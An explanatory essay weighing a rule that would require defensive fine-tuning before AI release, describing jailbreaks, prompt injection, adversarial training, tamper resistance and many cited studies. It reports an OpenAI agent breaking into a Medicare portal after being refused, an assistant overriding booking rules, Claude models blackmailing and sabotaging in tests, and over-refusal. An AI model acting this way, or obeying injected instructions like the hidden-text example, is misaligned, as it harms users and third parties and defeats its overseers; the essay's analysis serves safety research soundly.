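# Should defensive fine-tuning be required before AI models are released?

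## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Defensive fine-tuning is extra training that a developer gives an already trained AI model to make its safety behaviour harder to break. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but explain it when a user presents the request as a chemistry exam or a scene in a novel. Defensive fine-tuning is meant to make the chatbot refuse those versions of the request too. The question is whether developers should have to do this training before they release a model.

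A rule that applies "before release" has to take effect at a particular stage, so it helps to know how companies make language models and what happens to the models afterwards.

### From pretraining to update

Training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next word over an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters (also called weights) a little each time. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model writes. After pretraining, the model is fluent and knows a great deal, but it doesn't consistently help people or refuse requests.

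Those habits come mostly from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as model conversations or answers that human raters have scored. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, for any update of the parameters that adapts a model to a later use, including safety training. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. Release can mean a finished product like a chat app, a paid connection through which other companies send the model questions, or a file of weights that anyone may download.

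Many models keep changing after release, as other companies adapt them and the original developer updates them. The base developer is the company that trained the general-purpose model; a downstream developer builds on that model, often by fine-tuning it again on its own data. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* divides the roles a little differently, into model developers, system developers and the organisations that deploy the result, and advises all of them to document who is responsible for what. Individuals can also adapt models, using cheap techniques that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, and they share their add-ons openly. Each update from the base developer that changes the weights also produces, strictly speaking, a different model.

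Later training can also undo earlier training. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a marked departure from a model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning. In their experiments, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples was enough to weaken the safety behaviour of models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Drift can also cause over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and a downstream developer with no bad intentions can make it out of date within hours.

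### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model in its website's chat window to answer questions about stock, opening hours and side effects. The developer has trained the model never to tell a customer what dose of a drug would kill someone.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might write that he is working on a crime novel and needs the pathologist to state the fatal dose. If the model supplies the number, he has jailbroken it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes the attacker's work as a search through one wording after another until the model produces the forbidden information.

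In prompt injection, someone puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads while doing something else. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether a product is in stock, and the assistant checks a supplier's web page. Someone has hidden an instruction on that page, in white type on a white background, for any AI that reads it to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The customer may never learn what happened. Prompt injection is especially serious for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them browse, run code or send messages, because they can act on the injected instructions.

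Robustness testing measures whether a model keeps its safety behaviour under deliberate attack, without changing the model. The pharmacy could pay a few people to try to get its assistant to reveal the fatal dose. If 30 of their 200 attempts work, the attack success rate is 15%. Searching for failures in this way is called red teaming, and programs can do it too. The most demanding testers act as adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their approach in response. If they learn that the assistant refuses requests containing the word "fatal", for example, they might switch to Portuguese.

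In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer would change the model by training it on the 30 successful attempts, each paired with the answer the assistant should have given. Defensive fine-tuning is a broader term that also covers, for example, training a model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning by someone else, which researchers liken to immunisation. If the developer overdoes either kind of training, the model may refuse to tell a parent the safe dose of paracetamol for a toddler.

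The pharmacy might prefer an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Gemma and Llama are open-weight, while GPT and Claude are proprietary. With an open-weight model, the pharmacy can keep its customers' questions on its own machines and retrain the model as it likes. Anyone else can retrain it too, including someone who wants to remove its refusals. A system-level safeguard is protection outside the weights, such as a filter that scans each answer for dosages before the customer sees it. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

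### Two demands that are easy to confuse

"Models should have to be robust before release" can mean that developers must test models under attack or that developers must train models to resist attack. A developer could do one without the other.

If a rule requires only testing and sets no level that the model must reach, a company can comply by running a thorough red-teaming exercise, finding that half the attacks succeed, filing the report and releasing the model. If the rule requires only training, a company can fine-tune on a public collection of known jailbreaks and never check what that achieved, which might be little. Li and colleagues found that defences from one phase of fine-tuning rarely held against attacks from another, so a developer can train in good faith against one danger and leave the model open to another.

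A good test result can also come from something other than training. Maloyan studied language models that grade the answers of other models, and attacked them with text designed to sway the verdict. The attack success rate reached 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. It fell to 19.3% when seven different models voted on each verdict, without any need to retrain Gemma on the attacks. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whether to test the whole system or the model alone, because a test of Gemma alone would show no improvement.

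### What the proposal would require

Under the proposal, a company must fine-tune a general-purpose language model to keep its safety behaviour under jailbreaks and prompt injection before making it available to customers or the public, whether as a product, through a paid API or as downloadable weights. The company must also test the fine-tuned model under attack before release and record the results. The same requirements apply whenever anyone releases a version with changed weights, including an update or adaptation. They do not apply to use inside the developer's own company.

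That wording leaves two large questions open. The first is whether the law should prescribe a technique, a level of performance or a documented procedure. The second is how base and downstream developers should divide the work when both have contributed to the weights.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance covering more than 300 references. They want defence against attack to become "a lifecycle governance requirement". Before deployment, high-risk AI systems would undergo threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), red teaming that adapts to the system's defences, and stress tests on standard benchmarks. Testers would work both with full access to the model's internals and with none. During deployment, organisations would log prompt injections, track the attack success rate, escalate incidents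 and manage patches. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that evidence of robustness could be used in procurement rules, third-party certification and sector-specific safety standards, with minimum thresholds and documentation for each update.

Jiang and colleagues' call continues to apply after release, whereas the proposal does so only when the weights change. The steps they list before deployment are all forms of analysis or testing rather than training. A minimum threshold would put pressure on developers to train, but developers could also meet it with filters, particularly since the call concerns systems, and a filter is part of a system. Jiang and colleagues therefore support the testing half of the proposal fairly directly, but the training half at most indirectly. Their review also gives a reason for caution about training, since they find that defences tuned to fixed attacks often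 degrade when the attacks change.

### A case outside the boundary: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the government's response includes plans for "strong mandatory safety and security protections" and a regulator to enforce them. People arguing for compulsory safety training will probably cite the case, so we should check whether it supports their argument.

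IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, during internal training and evaluation, to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

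OpenAI noticed the incident in August while reviewing old training runs and told the agency on 10 September. It has consistently said it found no evidence of access to patient records, but its account of credentials changed. In the September email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. Its later public statement, as reported by IT-Online, included credentials among the things the model retrieved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

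Training against hostile inputs probably would not have prevented this, because no hostile input has come to light. Adversarial fine-tuning teaches a model to respond safely when somebody tries to manipulate it. Here the developer made a harmless request, the portal refused the agent access, and the agent, in Albanese's words as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The model lacked the habit of stopping when somebody else's computer refused it entry. If the portal's pages had contained a hidden line urging visiting agents to break in, that would have been prompt injection, which the proposal clearly covers.

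Defensive fine-tuning might carry over to other situations, so that a model trained to keep to its limits under pressure from an attacker would also keep to them when a task is frustrating. But OpenAI made different repairs after a separate episode in which a model had pursued misaligned actions during long sessions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company found the model was less reliable at remembering instructions over long runs and changed its training to correct that. OpenAI also argued for tests that look more like actual use, and it let users inspect what the model was doing.

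A second obstacle is timing. A requirement that applies before release would not have covered this model, because it was experimental and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It also lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. The remedies now under discussion start earlier. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised a parliamentary inquiry that the company would add monitoring during the training of new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the planned regulator would oversee security controls throughout development and deployment. The inquiry's final report envisages independent evaluators with employee-like access to a laboratory's systems, according to a summary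 by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

Moving the deadline earlier would not bring the case inside the proposal, though, because the same kind of failure occurs in tools that customers already use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that was asked to book a gym class. Without the user's approval, it booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency calls this goal misalignment, meaning that the assistant achieved the task in a way its user did not intend. A tester who asked the assistant to make an ordinary booking when the class was full might have found the problem in an hour before release, whereas weeks of jailbreak attempts could have missed it.

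The Medicare breach is good evidence for controls on what developers let experimental agents access and for prompt reporting, but it adds very little to the case for defensive fine-tuning before release.

### The case for a requirement, as premises

The argument for the proposal depends on all six claims below. The first matters most, because good drafting and enforcement can't make a useless requirement useful. If the fourth is false, a rule would only formalize what companies already do, which might still benefit their customers but would achieve much less.

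1. Defensive fine-tuning reduces harm. It makes successful misuse rarer or less serious than it would be with the other available safeguards alone.
2. Tests can verify it. Before release, an examiner can tell a model that will hold up under attack from one that will not.
3. Regulators can write a rule that secures it, so that a company which complies has in fact made its model harder to break.
4. Developers would not do enough unprompted.
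5. Lawmakers can place the duty on companies able to meet it, meaning those with the necessary access to the weights, the skill and the knowledge of how people will use the model.
6. The cost is proportionate to the harm avoided, counting the burden on small developers and the harmless requests that a more guarded model refuses.

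## How defensive fine-tuning works

Defensive fine-tuning builds on ordinary refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. Developers usually add a stage in which the model writes several answers, human raters or a scoring program pick the better ones, and the developer adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. A model trained this way usually refuses a plainly worded harmful request, but a jailbreak may still get it to comply.

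### Why ordinary refusals are shallow

Language models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of the answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

Researchers studied two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a version with safety training and a base version without it. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the share fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1%. The base model looks fairly safe with these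 openings because it had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows them.

Conversely, when Qi and colleagues made the safety-trained Llama begin its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Much of this happens because training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Lowering the first probability can therefore bring the product close to zero, even if the rest of the answer remains as probable as before, given that first token. The usual training material doesn't correct this. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then stop halfway, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces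 the middle of a harmful answer, where a rater could mark it down.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training models on answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came immediately. In the other half, it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, even if that cut off a sentence. They mixed in harmless instructions, which they trained the model to answer as it had before. Forcing the trained model to begin with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, and forcing forty did so in 4.5%.

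The training was less effective against an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. That attack's success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Its general abilities hardly changed, although its score on one test of helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

### Training on the worst input an attacker can find

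Recovery examples are fixed in advance. Adversarial fine-tuning goes further by searching for inputs that defeat the model as it currently stands and training on those. It has two levels, because an attacker picks the input that does most damage and the developer picks the weights that keep the damage small:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta;\,x',\,y)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(b,z)\sim B}\big[L(\theta;\,b,\,z)\big]$$

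The symbols have these meanings:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and "min" means that the developer looks for the weights that make the whole expression as small as possible.
- x is a harmful request, y is the safe response to it, and D is the collection of such pairs.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, in practice an average over the examples.
- A(x) is the permitted set, meaning every altered version of x that the attacker may use. Each altered version is an x′, and "max" picks the one that does worst for the developer.
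- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less likely to give the intended response.
- b is a harmless request, z is a good answer to it, and B is the collection of those pairs.
- λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how much usefulness counts against safety.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) has the same structure but writes the inner part slightly differently, as a search for the prompt most likely to draw out a harmful response.

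Suppose the pharmacy's supplier has two candidate sets of weights. For simplicity, the loss is the share of answers that go wrong, and the permitted set has only three wordings.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| States the fatal dose when asked outright | 1% | 5% |
| States it for a crime novel | 2% | 10% |
| States it for a pharmacology exam | 60% | 25% |
| Refuses a harmless question | 5% | 20% |

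Candidate 1's failure rate averages 21% across the three harmful wordings, but this understates the risk because a customer who tries all three will settle on the exam wording. The inner "max" therefore takes each candidate's highest failure rate, which is 60% for Candidate 1 and 25% for Candidate 2. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 and 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the supplier chooses Candidate 2. With λ = 3, the totals are 0.75 and 0.85, so the supplier chooses Candidate 1. Two developers could follow the same procedure in good faith and release very different models because they chose different values of λ.

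The permitted set, A(x), matters at least as much. If it contains only English requests, the training does not directly target safety in Portuguese. The set is also far too large to search completely. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and Maloyan describes the inner search as a hard combinatorial problem. Developers therefore use the worst input they find, which may not be the worst in the set. The loss they measure is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a weak search can make a model look safer than it is.

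### The training loop

The developer first needs attacks. People can write them, as in the pharmacy's red-teaming exercise, but large-scale training needs far more than people can supply. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model as the attacker. The attacker proposed a message, received the reply from the model in training and a grading program's pass-or-fail result, then revised the message, repeating this until it ran out of attempts. The researchers never updated the attacker, but its attacks grew harder during training because the model it got feedback from was improving.

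Other researchers train the attacker as well, an approach known as self-play. This can fail when the attacker refuses to write attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where attacker and defender shared weights, a version built on Llama 3.1 refused 25.27% of the time. Versions built on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, almost never refused.

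Developers then need a safe response to pair with each successful attack. A stock refusal is the easiest to produce, but it can be wrong. For example, if someone has hidden an instruction in an email that the user wants summarised, the model should summarise the email and ignore the instruction. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google obtained such responses for Gemini 2.5. Google's researchers generated many thousands of successful attacks, ran the model again with an explicit warning at the end of the prompt, and kept only the answers in which the model did what the user had asked.

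A second drawback of stock refusals is that they can reproduce the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model that had already gone through adversarial training on stock refusals and forced it to begin with a compliant opening, and its refusals dropped sharply. They also proved that two models can have the same loss on a set of stock refusals even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof treats the probabilities at different points in an answer as independent, but in a real network they depend on shared weights. The result therefore shows that the training doesn't guarantee recovery, but it doesn't predict what a given model will do.

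Their alternative uses two copies of the model. The attacked copy receives the attacked request and writes an answer. The clean copy receives the original request, which it would normally refuse, and supplies probabilities for each next token of the attacked copy's answer. Training moves the attacked copy's probabilities towards the clean copy's by penalising the difference, measured as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, suppose the attacked copy gives 80% to a word that continues complying and 20% to a word that turns back, while the clean copy gives them 10% and 90%. The penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It is zero when the two copies agree and largest when the attacked copy favours words that the clean copy doesn't. The trained model refused or deflected more often than the comparison model after every length of compliant opening that the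 researchers tried, though it still had the drawback of refusing some harmless requests.

Next the developer mixes in harmless requests. The most useful ones look dangerous. For example, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which the model holds a password and is told that it is not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. Without such tasks, a model can score well by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". The researchers also added some ordinary work, such as writing and using tools. The model they trained, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, kept its scores on science and mathematics tests, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

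Developers train the model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer raises the probability of the prepared safe response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Google used both methods for Gemini 2.5.

The developer then tests the new model. The test has to include situations that were absent from training, or a good score may only show that the model memorised its training examples. Google, for instance, trained on attacks that misused an email tool and kept a calendar tool for the test. The attacks must also be new. A set of attacks made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, but new attacks that the researchers optimised against Gemini 2.5 had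 success rates far above 18% in most of their tests. The next round of training uses these new attacks.

### What the search costs

The extra computing comes mainly from the search for attacks. A forward pass through the model computes its output, and a backward pass computes how small changes would alter the loss. Let c be the cost of one of each on a batch of examples. An ordinary training update costs c. If the developer first improves the attack in K steps, and each step needs its own forward and backward pass, the search costs Kc. Adding the update gives

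$$Kc + c = (K+1)\,c,$$

which is K + 1 times the cost of ordinary training.

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning takes 1,000 updates of 6 seconds each, or 100 minutes. With K = 10, the same 1,000 updates take 1,100 minutes, just over 18 hours. If the developer attacks only a fifth of the examples in each batch, the multiple is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the run takes 5 hours. Reusing a pool of attacks over several updates also shortens the run, but the model then trains on attacks it may already have learned to resist.

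The rule assumes that a search step takes about as much computation as a training step, which is far from true for some attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks by the computation they use, includes one that changes a string token by token and tests 128 candidates at every step. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, an ordinary update takes 3. A search step in this attack takes about 3 + 128 = 131 units if the candidates are as long as the training examples, or nearly 44 times as much as an ordinary update. Ten such steps before every update would make training take about 440 times as much computation. Changing the assumed figure for the backward pass makes little difference, because testing the 128 candidates takes most of the computation.

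Training a separate attacker takes a fixed amount of compute that K does not include, though a developer can use the same attacker for several models. A developer can instead skip the search and penalise the model for being too sensitive to small changes in its input. Maloyan notes that this usually takes less compute than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

### What each method assumes about the attacker

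The search can take less computation if the developer adjusts the numbers that represent words instead of searching for the words themselves. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The developer can shift these numbers in whichever direction most increases the chance of a harmful answer, which takes one forward and one backward pass per step. Some versions shift the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its inner layers. Researchers had established both approaches by 2024.

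*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a way to give the most effective attacks more weight in training. In its simplest form, an attack's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so if two attacks had losses of 1 and 3, the stronger one would get 88% of the weight. The paper reports substantially lower attack success with a similar amount of computation to earlier methods of this kind.

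This kind of training assumes an attacker who can make any small change to the numbers that represent a request. No customer in a chat window can do that, so within the range of small changes, the training prepares the model for an attacker stronger than a real one. But a customer can express the same intention in completely different words, which may fall far outside that range. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point to a method that addresses this by generating new harmful requests as well as altering existing ones.

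Representation rerouting, which researchers introduced in 2024 under the name "circuit breakers", starts from the harmful output instead. While a model writes something dangerous, its activations tend to show a recognisable pattern. The developer trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces that pattern, while the activations for harmless text stay unchanged. A model that starts to comply then produces a refusal or nonsense. Li and colleagues list the elimination of harmful features among the ways to immunise a model before others fine-tune it. The developer doesn't need to foresee the wording of an attack, but harmful answers must produce different activations from harmless ones. An attacker who hides a dangerous question among many innocent instructions may be able to make that difference less clear.

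A developer can also train the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, including how a written policy applies to the request. Training rewards the model when this reasoning leads to a good answer. This suits requests that nobody anticipated, because the model can apply a rule about lethal doses to a crime novel without having seen such a case in training. The method assumes that the attacker cannot take over the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attacks in which a document contains text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. After further adversarial training, they worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

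Training against prompt injection relies on a ranking of sources. OpenAI ranks its system instructions first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's, and finally tool outputs, such as the text of a web page. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. Guo and colleagues used this ranking to automate grading. In their tasks, the top-ranked message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and the attacker may write only lower-ranked messages. Training on these tasks raised the share of cases in which the model resisted human testers, who adapted their attacks to it, from 63.8% to 88.2%.

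The assumption is that attackers can write only in a low-ranked position. A user's harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction only if someone has put a rule against it at the top. When the researchers put a safety policy there, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. A downstream developer that leaves the policy out may get much less benefit from the same training.

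### Simulating someone else's fine-tuning

All of these methods assume that the attacker can't change the model's weights. If the weights are open, an attacker can change them with very little training. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with only six training updates on 100 harmful examples. Tamper resistance is training meant to keep a model's safeguards working after this kind of retraining.

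The task is easier when whoever runs the fine-tuning wants to keep the model safe. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the procedure even if its customer supplies harmful data. For such companies, Qi and colleagues devised a version of fine-tuning that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer. When models were trained on the same 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with this method, compared with 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

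In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use another model to rewrite 5% of the fine-tuning examples in a more safety-conscious tone while keeping their information. They favour versions that the model being trained predicts less well, since it may learn more from them. Developers can add the rewritten examples before, during or after fine-tuning. These examples replace the originals, so they require no extra training updates, but rewriting them takes additional computing.

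With a hostile downloader, the developer can only prepare the weights beforehand. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, which they presented at an AI conference in 2026, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{T}\; L_{\text{harm}}\big(T(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{cap}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon .$$

Here T is any fine-tuning the attacker might carry out, and T(θ) is the resulting set of weights. L_harm measures how far those weights favour harmful answers over safe ones, L_cap measures how badly the model does at ordinary work before any attack, and ε (epsilon) is the largest loss of ability the developer will accept. The formula has the same two levels as before, but the attacker now changes the weights instead of the input. Solving it directly would require running a complete fine-tuning attack before every defensive update. If an attack takes 500 updates, then K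 = 500 and training takes about 501 times as much computation.

AntiDote replaces that attack with a shortcut. A small second network reads the model's activations as it processes a harmful request and, in a single pass, generates an add-on to the weights that makes a harmful answer more likely. Training alternates between two phases. First the researchers freeze the model and train the small network to produce more damaging add-ons. Then they freeze the small network and train the model to prefer the safe answer even with the add-on in place. They remove the add-on before training the model on ordinary tasks, so that learning to be useful doesn't interfere with learning to resist the attack.

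Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten open-weight models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, using 52 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and direct changes to the weights. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and lowered performance on tests of general ability by less than 0.5%. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, fine-tuning on partly harmful data left 9.8% of answers harmful with AntiDote, compared with 13.5% with Booster, the best of the earlier methods, and 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 27.4% is the relative drop from Booster to AntiDote, a difference of 3.7 percentage points.

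Booster, an older method, slightly outperformed AntiDote on one of the ten models. Its lead was larger after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, where 6.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.8% for AntiDote. Booster and another older method also did marginally better against attacks that hide a harmful request among harmless instructions, apparently because the activations then look normal.

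A larger doubt is whether AntiDote would stop the attacker Sanyal and colleagues want to protect against, who has unlimited access and can retrain every weight for as long as they like. The training simulates only attacks that use small add-ons, and the main comparison used fine-tuning data that was 80% harmless, though a determined attacker has no reason to dilute the harmful data. AntiDote is good evidence that developers can make tampering less effective with a modest loss of usefulness, but much weaker evidence that a model would withstand an attacker with time and money.

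### What developers reported using in 2026

The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September. It credits new "robustness safety training techniques" for Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI used adversarial training against prompt injection, with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it keeps for internal use. The card also describes models that reason about OpenAI's policies, and training that lets Astra refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk.

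OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing its original task. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or one of its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and it used as much compute on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI took half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that was not used in training, to check whether the protection worked against unfamiliar attackers.

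Less is public about Anthropic, the maker of Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company used reinforcement learning on simulated web pages containing prompt injections, rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In its document on those models, Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems by changing the standing instructions in its chat app, and was working to address them in training for future releases. The most detailed description of Google's method is still the 2025 account of Gemini 2.5.

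These accounts show that at least some leading developers use adversarial fine-tuning on their main products, but they don't let an outsider judge how thoroughly. For example, OpenAI's description of GPT-Red omits the number of attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and the share of harmless material mixed in with them. An inspector enforcing a requirement for this training would have to ask for both.

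## How much it protects, compared with other safeguards

Developers that use defensive fine-tuning usually report how often attacks succeeded before and after it. These figures alone don't establish Premise 1, which holds only if the training prevents harm that filters, monitoring and limits on access would have let through.

### Known attacks and new ones

The training works best against attacks that resemble its own examples. Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples cut the success rate of attacks that force the model to begin with a harmful response by more than 90%, but only halved the success rate of an attack the training didn't cover. Gemini 2.5 likewise resisted attacks made for its predecessor much better than new ones, and OpenAI's best result was against a kind of attack the company had trained against.

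The most encouraging result against new attacks comes from Guo and colleagues, whose training cut the success rate of adaptive human testers by about two-thirds. Those testers were trying to make the model break a higher-ranked rule, so the result may not apply to attempts to extract dangerous knowledge. Published defences generally lose much of their measured protection when attackers study them and adapt.

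Current models differ enormously in how well they resist prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from a public tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. (Nvidia helped Gray Swan introduce 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, so favouritism is not an obvious explanation.)

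A rate near 2% is therefore achievable, at least on this test. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from defensive fine-tuning, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and much else. Even a model's own developer may find this hard to work out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

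### Results that depend on the model

A low attack success rate after training can also mean that the attack was never much of a threat to that model, so a developer could report an excellent result for a defence that did nothing. Li and colleagues ran representative attacks and defences on the same hardware with the same procedure. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on older models but were much less effective on recent open-weight ones. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off. Earlier work on larger models had reported that a backdoor planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to others, but it didn't carry over at all in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

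How well a defence worked depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. Li and colleagues say that building defences that keep working when the configuration changes is an open problem. Evidence that a defence works on one model is therefore weak support for using it on another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

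A defence from one phase of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks from another, so a cautious developer will want several, but these can interfere with each other. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested 700 combinations of machine-learning defences and found cases in which one made another less effective. The outcome depended on the stage at which the developer applied each defence and on the order within a stage. The defences come from machine learning in general, and some protect privacy or detect copying rather than resist attack, so the study doesn't measure how defences for language models interact. It does suggest that a developer should test the finished combination, even if each defence has passed its own test.

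### What carries over beyond the training examples

Developers cannot write a training example for every situation in which a model might go wrong, so the protection depends heavily on whether the training generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault that can occur without an attacker. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal.

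The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

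The researchers got better results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, though these looked quite unlike the tests. About 3 million tokens of such conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

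More varied training also helped. Anthropic's existing safety exercises were mostly harmful requests or jailbreak attempts in an ordinary chat. The researchers kept the requests but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster during training.

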